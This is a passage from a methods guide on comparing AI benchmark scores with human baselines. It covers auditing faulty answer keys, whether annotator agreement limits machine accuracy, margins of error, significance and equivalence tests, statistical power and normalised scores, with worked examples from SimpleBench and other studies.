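Agreement among strong participants on an option other than the keyed one is a reliable sign that the key is wrong. Suppose five participants are each right 85% of the time on items with four options, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other three. If the key is right, the chance that at least four of them choose the same wrong option is about 1 in 11,000. If the key is wrong and the right answer is one of the other options, the chance that at least four choose the right answer is 84%. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with 60 wrong keys of this kind, flagging every item where at least four participants choose the same unkeyed option would flag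 about 50 of the 60 and almost no sound items.

However, real participants share misconceptions, so someone still needs to check a flagged key before changing it. This matters most on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. Its designers marked 6% of human answers false, and suspected that only about a third of those reflected disagreement with their own view. The rule also misses items whose options are all wrong, because strong participants will spread their answers across the options or leave the item blank.

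With many more answers per item, a designer can use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each answerer's ability and each item's difficulty together. It can flag items that strong answerers miss and weak ones get right. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applied such a method to answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the items it flagged, 81% had a wrong or subjective key, compared with 3% of the others.

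If the method flagged 50 of 1,000 items, about 40 of those would be faulty, and a 3% error rate among the 950 it passed would add about 28 more. Models can also share mistakes, so when they agree on an answer that differs from the key, that answer needs the same check as one people agree on.

### When people say an item has no answer

Participants may also call an item unanswerable, and the designer then has to decide whether the item is flawed or the participant is wrong. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) faced this decision in *EgoIntent*, which uses short first-person videos of everyday tasks. Each clip stops just before the outcome of an action becomes visible, and the viewer has to say what the person is trying to do, why, and what they will do next. Three people answered these questions for 320 clips, and each answer earned up to 100 points for matching the key in meaning. Calling a question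 unanswerable earned zero.

| Question | Human score | Judged answerable | Human score when judged answerable | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the person trying to do? | 78.3 | 91.6% | 85.5 | 59.7 |
| Why? | 73.1 | 84.9% | 86.1 | 56.2 |
| What will they do next? | 60.8 | 70.8% | 85.9 | 45.5 |

The fourth column is the second divided by the third. When people thought a question had an answer, they did equally well on all three kinds of question. Their overall score is much lower for predicting the next action than for naming the current one only because they thought more of the prediction questions had no answer, and those questions were scored as zero.

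To separate human inability from ambiguity, Pan and colleagues define a second score for people and models that counts only the items at least two of the three people found answerable. For questions about the next action, this removes 29.1% of the clips. At most one person can have earned points on each removed clip, so the human score on the remaining clips must be between about 72 and 86, up from 60.8 on all clips.

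People found the next action answerable in 64% of clips shorter than a second and 77% of clips lasting four to ten seconds, which suggests that many clips contain too little evidence, though a more perceptive viewer might have been able to answer some of the removed ones. The three people agreed only moderately on which clips were answerable, with a kappa of 0.44 for the next action, so three other people would have removed a somewhat different set.

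Some clips that most people found answerable are still ambiguous. In 32.8% of all the clips, participants gave several reasonable next actions. Even the most skilled viewer could not know which of several equally plausible actions would follow, yet the model judge gives at least 90 points for clearly naming the one that did and only 45 to 69 for a listed alternative.

### What recent audits found

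Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of them in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked explanation, several models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. If an item looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections. In one item, the answer key listed a certain acceptance rate as below 1 because different software routines give slightly different numerical results. The question was about the theory, in which the rate is exactly 1, so a correct answer was marked wrong.

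The audit found 668 items sound as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so neither the share of items revised (46%) nor the share revised or uncertain (73%) is an error rate. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the text-only questions rose from 40.4% to 48.2% after the revision. On the items whose question or answer had changed, it rose from 19.0% to 48.9%. If nothing else affected its score, those items make up 7.8/29.9, or about 26%, of the text-only set. A perfect answerer would therefore have scored at least 74% on the original text-only set if every uncertain key was right, and possibly less if some were wrong.

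The models were far below that bound, but the errors still lowered their scores by between 8 and 12 points. Correcting the errors also narrowed some gaps between models, with Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7.1 points to 4.9. However, the experts could consult models' answers while repairing items, which may have biased some new keys towards the answers models tend to give.

Other audits looked only at suspicious items. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three model judges to check 450 of the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, where each label records which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The number of wrong labels was 191 if one judge's verdict was enough, 118 if two had to agree and 38 if all three did.

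| Benchmark | Items checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | all 2,500 | 26.7% sound, 45.7% revised, 27.6% uncertain |
| EgoIntent | a stratified sample of 756 | 4.2% needed correction |
| English word senses | 363 flagged items | 58% of the keys changed |
| HH-RLHF | 450 flagged pairs | 8% to 42% of the labels wrong |

The values in the last two rows can't be used as e, because the auditors chose items that were likely to be faulty. Dividing HH-RLHF's wrong labels by all 8,552 pairs gives 0.4% to 2.2%, but this misses any errors among the unchecked pairs. To estimate e, a designer has to check every item or a random sample.

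### Repairing, deleting and rescoring

If the answer key is wrong, the designer can correct it, keep the item, and regrade the stored answers. Correcting the question takes more work, because the old answers were to a different question. Models can answer the new version in minutes, but the original participants may no longer be available. If they aren't, the human baseline has to leave out the reworded items, and so do the models' scores in any comparison with it.

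Human and model scores both need to be recalculated even if the designer only deletes faulty items. Suppose people score 80% and a model scores 82% on a benchmark where the answer key is wrong for 6% of items, and neither gives the keyed answer on any of those items. Deleting them raises the scores to 85% and 87%. If the designer updates only the model's score, its lead appears to grow from two points to seven.

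Deletion can also change what the benchmark measures. Zhai and colleagues repaired items only in mathematics, the sciences and computing, where experts could settle on an answer, and left doubtful items in other fields as uncertain. Deleting all the uncertain items would therefore shift the exam away from the humanities. If participants' answers decide which items to delete, the human baseline has to come from different people, as it would for ARC-AGI-2's puzzles.

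In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) measured how deleting flawed questions changes model rankings. They used model judges to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules for writing exam questions, then removed every item that broke at least two. Among ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of items at random changed the order less. However, the judges were only moderately reliable, and a badly written question can still have a correct answer key.

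Repairs can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Language models wrote many of its additional wrong options, and Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how an element's atomic number changes, and its options include both "zero" and "does not change". MMLU-Redux, which instead corrects answer keys and ambiguous questions, worked better, with the ten models averaging 81% on it and 79% on the original.

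Even careful human review leaves some errors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that later checks found problems in SWE-bench Verified, although people had already filtered its programming tasks. A corrected benchmark therefore needs a version number and a new estimate of e.

### Is agreement between people a ceiling for machines?

Many researchers treat agreement between annotators as an upper bound. They reason that if two people agree on only 75% of items, the rest have no settled answer, so a program can't score above 75%.

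Some early results seemed to support this. In *Rule Writing or Annotation*, programs learned to find noun phrases from one person's labels and scored almost as well as that person against the same key. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* took as its main hypothesis that human agreement limits a program's performance, and found three datasets on which performance approached that level. But a program that scores just below human agreement may simply not be good enough to exceed it.

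Simple arithmetic shows why a better one can. Suppose two annotators label yes-or-no items and each is right 80% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%), which makes 68%. A program that is always right agrees with each of them 80% of the time. In general, if each annotator is right with probability p, the program's advantage over their agreement is

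p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is positive whenever p is between 50% and 100%. The annotators' agreement suffers from two people's mistakes and the program's score from only one person's.

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen searched for the origin of the claim that agreement between human annotators sets a ceiling on machine performance. They found six publications that made the claim, none of which cited evidence. They also found 20 language-processing systems that had beaten human agreement, with a median score of 0.84 against a median agreement of 0.75. Part of that gap may come from comparing different measures, since researchers often report agreement as kappa, which subtracts chance agreement, and a program's performance as F1, which doesn't. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) found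 the same pattern in grammatical labelling, where the best programs' published accuracies were higher than the agreement between people who labelled 300 sentences from scratch.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided such complications by simulating both the annotation and the model training. Each item was a random number x, and two simulated annotators each labelled it positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 labelled items, half from each annotator. On 100 new items, the model's F1 against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The model always gave the more likely label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the other one by chance.

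The model could still outperform the annotators when Richie and colleagues gave them different thresholds or made them more consistent, but it could do worse when the annotators used information it didn't have. Older programs missed much of what people notice in a text, which may be why the ceiling seemed like a real limit for so long.

Agreement between annotators is still a useful sign of difficulty. In the simulation, runs with higher agreement also tended to have higher model scores. But agreement also depends on who the annotators are and how well they are prepared. The coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had no training or practice, and the paper notes that a trained team would probably have agreed more. To learn what a given level of agreement means for scores, a designer can simulate it, as *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with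 Subjective Labels* (2018) proposes, using the benchmark's own measure.

### What agreement reveals about human accuracy

Agreement does limit how accurate the annotators themselves can be, even if nobody knows the right answers. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove this for items that each have one correct label:

1. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right.
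2. Assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their individual accuracies.
3. Averaging over all pairs of K annotators, and counting each person as agreeing with themselves, gives

average human accuracy ≤ √[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i and j agree)]

If five annotators agree with each other 80% of the time, the average inside the root is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84, so their average accuracy is at most √0.84, or 91.7%. Leaving out each annotator's agreement with themselves gives a tighter bound of √0.8, or 89.4%. This bound holds if the annotators are equally accurate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it otherwise.

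A second theorem gives a minimum for the model's true accuracy, which is its agreement with the key. This holds if, when the key is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. If this minimum is above the human maximum, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu and colleagues applied this to SST, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. SST has three annotators per item and SNLI has five.

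| Task | Human maximum, proved | Human maximum, approximate | Best model's agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five labels | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| SST, two labels | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

The best models passed both human limits on two of the three tasks. After allowing for chance variation in a finite test set, Xu and colleagues report confidence of at least 62% that the model beats the average annotator on two-label SST, and 99.99% on SNLI. But these figures use the approximate limit. With the proved limit, the same method gives only about 71% for SNLI and no assurance for SST.

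The assumption about the model is the weakest part of the argument. Xu and colleagues could check it only on two artificial tasks, in which people and programs identified the most common colour or shape in computer-generated images. Models for SST and SNLI are trained on human labels, so they may also learn people's shared mistakes. If a model repeats errors in the answer key, its agreement with the key overstates its accuracy. The theorems also assume that every sentence has one correct label, which is doubtful for a lukewarm film review.

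Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliably correct labels to test the assumptions. For SNLI, experts could look for items that most annotators got wrong, then count how often the model gave the right label and how often it repeated the annotators' mistake.

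## Statistical tests for comparing models with people

Most human baselines come from a few dozen people or fewer, each answering part of a benchmark. Another group of equally able people, or another set of equally hard items, would have produced a somewhat different score. A researcher comparing a baseline with a model's score therefore has to work out how much of the gap could be due to chance.

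### The margin of error of a human score

If a share p of n independent answers is right, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score is roughly how far the score would vary if researchers repeated the study with new answers. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For 80 right answers out of 100, the standard error is 4 points and the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Halving the interval's width requires four times as many answers.

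Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error under every benchmark score, along with the number of questions. The formula above applies only to answers scored 0 or 1. For partial-credit scores, such as token F1, the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n. Miller notes that a report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the 0-or-1 formula for F1 scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

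The simple interval fails when the sample is small and the score is close to 0% or 100%. Someone who gets 23 of 25 questions right would have an interval from 81% to 103%, and someone who gets all 25 right would have no margin of error at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 75% to 98% for 23 right answers and 87% to 100% for 25.

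### Answers from the same person

These formulas assume that every answer is independent, which isn't true of answers from the same person. If each person gives m answers, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from one person, the variance of the human score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective number of independent answers. This equals the actual number of answers if ρ is 0 and the number of people if ρ is 1.

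Even a small ρ matters when people answer many items. If each person answers 25 items and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 2.2, so 225 answers provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. If mean accuracy is 84%, a ρ of 0.05 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

The results of SloPragEval, the test of implied meanings in Slovene, are detailed enough to estimate ρ. The 57 volunteers' scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, and with 50 questions each, luck alone would produce 5.2. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 3 points for real differences between people. Squaring that and dividing by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.007, and therefore a design effect of about 1.3.

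A simpler method gives the same result when everyone answers the same number of items. The standard error is then the standard deviation of people's scores divided by the square root of the number of people. For SloPragEval, that is 6/√57, or 0.8 points, compared with 0.7 if all 2,850 answers had been independent. This method needs no estimate of ρ, which is a good reason to publish every participant's score.

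Items can also come in groups. In DROP, a reading benchmark, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and anyone who misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for a model on DROP after allowing for the groups, three times the 0.44 from the simple formula. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, allowing for the groups changed the standard error by only 10%.

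### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has more than 200 six-option questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a software company's summary of the benchmark's technical report, adds that the participants were native English speakers who each answered 25 random questions, with pen and paper and a suggested three minutes per question. Together they covered all 204 questions, so at least 183 have only one human answer.

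Treating the 225 answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval of 83.7% ± 4.8. With a ρ of 0.05, the standard error rises to 3.7 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because nine people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ. The t distribution accounts for this and gives a multiplier of 2.31, which widens the margin to ±8.4 points and the interval to about 75% to 92%.

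The 0.05 is an assumption, and it may be too high. Tabbit reports that the leaderboard also lists a highest human score of 95.4%. If nine equally able people answered 25 questions each and averaged 83.7%, the luckiest would score about 95%, so the top score isn't evidence that these people differed much. But the 100% ceiling limits how far a strong participant can stand out, and the top score doesn't show how low the weakest participant scored. The true margin is probably between 5 and 8 points. The nine individual scores would give a more direct estimate, because the standard error is their standard deviation divided by 3.

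No number of right answers out of 25 gives the reported 95.4%, and none out of 225 gives the reported 83.7%, so some people probably answered more or fewer than 25 questions.

Nine people were more than enough when SimpleBench was new, but the sample became too small as models improved. An earlier version of the benchmark's introduction compared the same human baseline of 83.7% with 41.7% for o1-preview, a gap five times as large as the wider margin. When Claude Fable scored 81.9%, SimpleBench still described people as outperforming every tested model, though a gap of 1.8 points is well within the margin of error. By September 2026, the leaderboard that Tabbit copied had Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, GPT-6 Astra at 83.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 82.4%, all within 3 points of the baseline.

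The model's score has a margin of error too. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times and the score is the average. Repeating the questions reduces the luck in individual answers, but the score still depends on which 200 or so questions the designers happened to write. For Claude Fable 5.1, this makes the standard error at most 2.4 points. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is

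√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

which comes to about 4.4 points here. Claude Fable 5.1 is 2.9 points ahead of the nine people, and the 95% interval for its lead runs from about −6 to +12. The data therefore can't show whether the model or people in general would do better on questions like these.

Before the site published the 83.7% figure, the benchmark's author, who goes by Philip, wrote that English speakers could score over 90%. The simple interval ends at 88.5%, which seems to rule out an average of 90%, but the wider interval doesn't rule it out, so the claim remains unsettled.

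### Choosing a test

A significance test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The right test depends on the kind of data and on whether people and the model answered the same items.

| Data | Test |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong answers to different items | Fisher's exact test |
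| Right or wrong answers to the same items, one human and one model answer each | McNemar's test |
| A pair of scores for each item or each person | Permutation test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Response times of two separate groups | Mann–Whitney test |

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard choice for comparing two systems on the same items. It works just as well for a person and a model. Suppose both answer 200 items:

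| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 130 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 22 |

The model scores 80% and the person 74%. The 152 items on which both are right or both are wrong can't show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If b is the number that only the model got right and c the number that only the person got right, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 18)² / 48 = 3.0

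which gives a p-value of about 0.08. An exact version of the test calculates how often 48 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18, and gives 0.11. Either way, the 6-point lead isn't significant.

Fisher's exact test on the same totals, 160 right against 148, gives a p-value of about 0.19. The evidence looks weaker because this test ignores the pairing and so allows for one side having had easier items. A paired test helps more when people and the model tend to miss the same items. Under Miller's formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two sets of item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

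McNemar's test requires the results for each item, but published totals are sometimes enough to show that a difference is significant. On 60 of K-BrowseComp's questions about Korean websites, people got 9 right and GPT-5.5 got 26 right. The difference is 17 however much the two sets of right answers overlap, so the p-value is highest if they don't overlap. Even then, with a split of 26 to 9, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.006. GPT-5.5's lead over these four searchers, who had a 30-minute limit, is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. The test doesn't show how four other searchers would have done.

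When several people answer each item, the human result for an item is a percentage. McNemar's test can't use percentages, but a permutation test can. The researcher subtracts the human score from the model's score on each item, then flips the sign of each difference at random, as if the labels "human" and "model" were interchangeable. This is repeated thousands of times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the original average.

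The same test works for people's total scores. Suppose a model beats five people by 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points on the items each person answered, and loses to a sixth by 1 point. Of the 64 ways to choose the signs of these six differences, four give an average at least as far from zero as the real one, so p is 4/64, or about 0.06. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks so that one extreme difference has less influence, gives the same p here.

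With five people, neither test can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Even if the model beats all five, p is 2/32, or about 0.06. A study that tests a model against five participants' total scores, such as LabOPBench's comparison with five PhD participants, would need at least one more person before either test could reach significance.

Response times need a different test because a few people who take breaks can distort an average. The Mann–Whitney test takes two separate groups of people, ranks all their times together, and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If the same people are timed under two conditions, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is the right choice.

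### Allowing for both people and items

A human baseline can look more precise than it is if the researcher considers only one source of random variation. The five people who answered the same 300 PsycheMME questions scored between 84.3% and 86.7%. Based on the spread of those scores alone, the margin of error is less than 2 points. But a different 300 questions could have been easier or harder for everyone, which could add a margin of up to 4 points.

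Bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data already collected, can cover both. The researcher:

1. draws as many people as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. draws the items in the same way;
3. keeps the answers that those people gave to those items;
4. calculates the human score, the model's score on the same items, and the difference;
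5. repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes. A study that samples both people and items uses such a scheme. Bootstrapping is least reliable with very few people. The part of the margin of error that comes from differences between people will be about 6% too small with nine people and about 11% too small with five.

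A mixed-effects logistic regression covers the same two sources of luck with an equation. If P is the probability that an answer is right,

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + bM + u + v

where M is 1 for the model's answers and 0 for people's, u is the ability of the person (zero for the model) and v is the easiness of the item. The software estimates how widely u and v vary instead of treating each person and item as a special case. The result of interest is b, the model's advantage. If b is 0.4, the odds of a right answer are about 1.5 times as high for the model, so on an item that a person has an 80% chance of getting right, the model has about an 86% chance.

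This method is especially useful when people answer different numbers of items, or when some get harder forms than others, because the equation adjusts for both. In the form above, though, it assumes that the model's advantage is the same on every item. Many items are easy for people and hard for models, or the reverse, so the researcher should let b vary from item to item. Otherwise the margin of error will be too small. The regression also needs a reasonable number of people, because it can't estimate how much ability varies from only four or five.

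### A study of 195 people

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) used Fisher's exact test and the Mann–Whitney test to compare how well people solve problems with how well they judge solutions. They paid 195 people from Prolific to solve three school-level maths problems and grade nine solutions. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, such as skipping a step or assuming the conclusion. A grade counted as correct if it gave full marks to a sound solution or less than full marks to a flawed one. Nobody saw the same problem twice, and half the participants did the grading first.

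| Task | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8% |
| Grading a sound solution | 83.1% |
| Grading a solution with faulty reasoning and a wrong answer | 80.3% |
| Grading a solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer | 74.5% |

Fisher's exact test showed a significant difference between the first and last rows. With about 585 answers to each task, a gap of 6.3 points gives a p-value of about 0.01. The Mann–Whitney test showed significant differences in response time between all four tasks, and solving took the longest.

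Both tests treat the answers as coming from separate people, but the same 195 people did every task. This probably did little harm to the accuracy comparison, because each person gave only three answers per task, which keeps the design effect small. And if people who are good at solving are equally good at grading, their ability raises both scores and cancels out of the difference, which makes Fisher's test slightly too conservative.

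The items are a bigger concern, because answers to the same item may be correlated. Each task had 60 items, with about ten answers to each, and people did little better than chance at spotting a missing step. If the correlation is above about 0.08, accounting for it could raise the p-value above 0.05. Some of that effect would cancel, because all four tasks drew on the same 60 problems. A mixed-effects regression with effects for both people and items would account for all of this.

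To show that people differ from models, the researchers have to compare the gap between solving and grading accuracy in people with the same gap in models, not just test people's accuracy. People's gap was 6.3 points, with a margin of about 5. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved at least 94.7% of the problems but graded only 51.6% of the deceptive solutions correctly, and this gap of at least 43 points is so much larger than people's that no test is necessary. The evidence that Claude Fable 5 has a larger gap than people is much weaker, because it graded 83.4% correctly and its gap could be as small as 11 points. About half of the models' deceptive solutions also came from a harder set of problems that the participants didn't see.

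### Common mistakes

Many comparisons treat the human baseline as an exact number. Suppose a model scores 86.6% on 5,000 questions, with a standard error of 0.5 points. Its lead over a baseline of exactly 83.7% is about six standard errors, which looks conclusive. But if the baseline has a standard error of 3.7 points, as SimpleBench's may have, the lead is less than one standard error. Testing the model on more questions would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the human baseline.

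An error bar can also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test items. Zhang and colleagues, who compared people and models at the game of 20 questions, report a success rate of 31% ± 3 for GPT-4 on everyday things. The 3 points are the standard deviation over five runs with the same 30 things to guess. This shows how much GPT-4's success rate varied between runs, but not how much it depended on which 30 things were used. With so few items, the choice of items could add a standard error of up to 8 points.

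Testing many models against one baseline raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 models were all exactly as good as people, and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one model would look significantly different at the 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 models p has to be below 0.0025. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold.

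The tests aren't independent, because every model is compared with the same group of people. If those people happen to be weaker than average, all 20 models will look too good. A correction for multiple tests limits how often this happens, but when it does, the agreement between the 20 results may look like strong confirmation. Only testing more people can guard against this.

Comparisons within a study also count toward the number of tests. Sun and colleagues' four tasks make six pairs, and they don't mention correcting for multiple comparisons. With a threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008, the difference between solving and grading deceptive solutions would narrowly miss significance. But the study was designed to make this comparison, and many statisticians would accept the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single main comparison chosen in advance.

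The most common mistake is probably to read a non-significant difference as proof that a model and people are equally good. In a small study, almost any difference will be non-significant. In the example with 200 items, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from about −1 to +13 points, so the result is consistent with a tie but also with the model being 13 points better than the person.

### Testing a claim of human-level performance

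To show that a model performs at human level, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and then runs two tests: whether the model is less than that margin below people, and whether it is less than that margin above them. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the model and people are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

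Suppose a model scores 86% and people score 85%, each on 1,000 independent answers. The 90% interval for the difference is about −1.6 to +3.6 points. This lies within a margin of 5 points, so by that standard the model is at human level. With a margin of 3 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends past +3.

If ρ is 0.05, the 90% interval for the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and people on SimpleBench runs from about −5 to +11 points. A researcher could call the two equivalent only if they considered a difference of 11 points unimportant.

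The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make any two scores equivalent. Differences between groups of people can help with this choice. On AwarenessBench, high-school students and engineers scored four points apart, so a claim that a model matches engineers would need a margin well below four points. Otherwise the high-school students might also count as matching engineers.

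Often the claim is only that a model is at least as good as people, so the upper limit doesn't matter. This one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test, and it requires the lower end of the 90% interval to be above the negative margin. The model in the example passes with a margin of 2 points because the interval starts at −1.6.

### How many answers are enough

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. *NLPStatTest* (2020), which describes software for comparing language systems, reports that planning for power is standard in psychology and clinical trials but rare in research on language systems.

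To detect a difference between true accuracies p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers. For 85% against 90%, that is about 680 answers from people and 680 from the model. The people's number then has to be multiplied by the design effect. With 25 answers each and a ρ of 0.05, the study needs about 1,500 human answers, or 60 people. With only ten answers each, it needs about 990 answers but 99 people. The better plan depends on whether it is harder to find people or to keep them for longer.

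The model's 680 answers must each be to a different question. Asking it the same 200 questions several times doesn't produce 680 independent answers, because the hard questions are repeated too.

Fewer items are needed if people and the model answer the same ones. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of the items, McNemar's test needs about 470 items to detect the same five-point difference. It needs fewer when their results differ less often.

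By these standards, SimpleBench's sample of nine people was large enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 12 points or more between a model and people. That was more than enough for o1-preview, but it is far too coarse for any model on the September 2026 leaderboard.

Studies with low power also exaggerate the effects they find. Card and colleagues illustrate this with a population in which 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people would detect the preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. The smaller survey reaches significance only when its sample is unusually one-sided, so its significant results put the preference well above 65%. For the same reason, a small baseline study that reports a significant human lead has probably overstated it.

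They also estimated the smallest improvement that each of several benchmarks could reliably detect. On WNLI, which has 147 items, a new model would have needed to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points, but the improvements researchers had claimed averaged 1.7. Human baselines are often measured on fewer than 147 items.

No simple formula gives the statistical power of a design in which people answer different numbers of items of varying difficulty, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes a true difference, generates thousands of artificial datasets with the planned numbers of people and items, and runs the chosen test on each. The power is the share of datasets that show a significant difference in the right direction. Since the true difference is unknown, it makes sense to try several values. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power after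 a study from the difference observed in it.

A designer who can afford only a fixed number of answers also has to decide whether to use more items or collect more answers to each. Miller gives a formula for repeated answers from models that can also serve as a rough guide for people, with each person's answer as one attempt. For n items with K attempts by the model and H human answers each, the smallest difference that the study can detect with 80% power is about

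2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²/K + τ²/H) / n]

Here ω² measures how much the true gap between people and the model varies from item to item, and σ² and τ² measure the luck in a single answer from the model and from a person. In one of his examples, ω² is 1/9 and the luck terms are both 1/6. With those values, 200 items and ten attempts by the model, the study could detect these differences:

| Human answers per item | Smallest detectable difference |
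|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 7.9 points |
| Unlimited | 7.1 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first five answers to each item, and after that only adding items helps much. The formula assumes that different people answer each item, so the real figures will be worse if a few people answer everything.

Researchers can sometimes entirely remove the randomness in a model's individual answers by using the probability it assigns to the right option. Miller recommends this where a model answers without writing out its reasoning. People can't report such probabilities, so the model is measured more finely than they are, which can affect the comparison. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* reports that Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model, reached ceiling-level accuracy when measured by its probabilities, and argues that earlier work had underestimated models and overestimated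 people. Researchers who use probabilities for the model should therefore also publish its score on ordinary answers and compare that score with the human baseline.

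## Reading a model's score against the baseline and the upper bound

Allowing for chance, a model's score may lie below the human baseline, between the baseline and the upper bound, or above both. A score below the baseline shows that typical people from the tested population did better than the model under the test's conditions. Different conditions can reverse the result. Kang and colleagues compared 20 models with people who saw images for different lengths of time, and the result reversed for seven of the models.

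A model that scores between the baseline and the upper bound beats the typical participant but still loses points that a better answerer might earn. How many of those points anyone could earn depends on how the bound was calculated, because a group can reach a majority-vote score but usually can't reach a per-item maximum. A score in this range doesn't show that the model matches specialists unless specialists set the baseline.

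The meaning of a score above the upper bound depends on how the bound was set. If the bound comes from people's combined answers, the model has done better than the group, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Dutch word puzzles. If it comes from errors in the answer key, either the designer has overestimated the errors or the model has matched some of the key's wrong answers. In both cases, the bound no longer measures headroom.

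### The normalised score

A normalised score expresses the model's position between the two figures as a percentage:

(model − baseline) / (upper bound − baseline)

If the model scores 88%, the baseline is 80% and the upper bound is 94%, the normalised score is (88 − 80)/(94 − 80), or 57%. The model's score is a little over halfway from a typical person's score to the highest attainable score. A model below the baseline gets a negative normalised score, and one above the upper bound gets more than 100%.

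Dividing by a small gap magnifies any error in the human figures. Here is what happens to the same model when one of the two figures changes:

| Baseline | Upper bound | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 94% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% | 57% |
| 85% | 94% | 33% |
| 80% | 91% | 73% |
| 80% | 97% | 47% |

A baseline of 80% based on 250 independent answers has a margin of error of about five points, so a single fairly large study could plausibly produce any of the first three rows. If the upper bound is also uncertain by three points, the normalised score could range from 25% to 81%.

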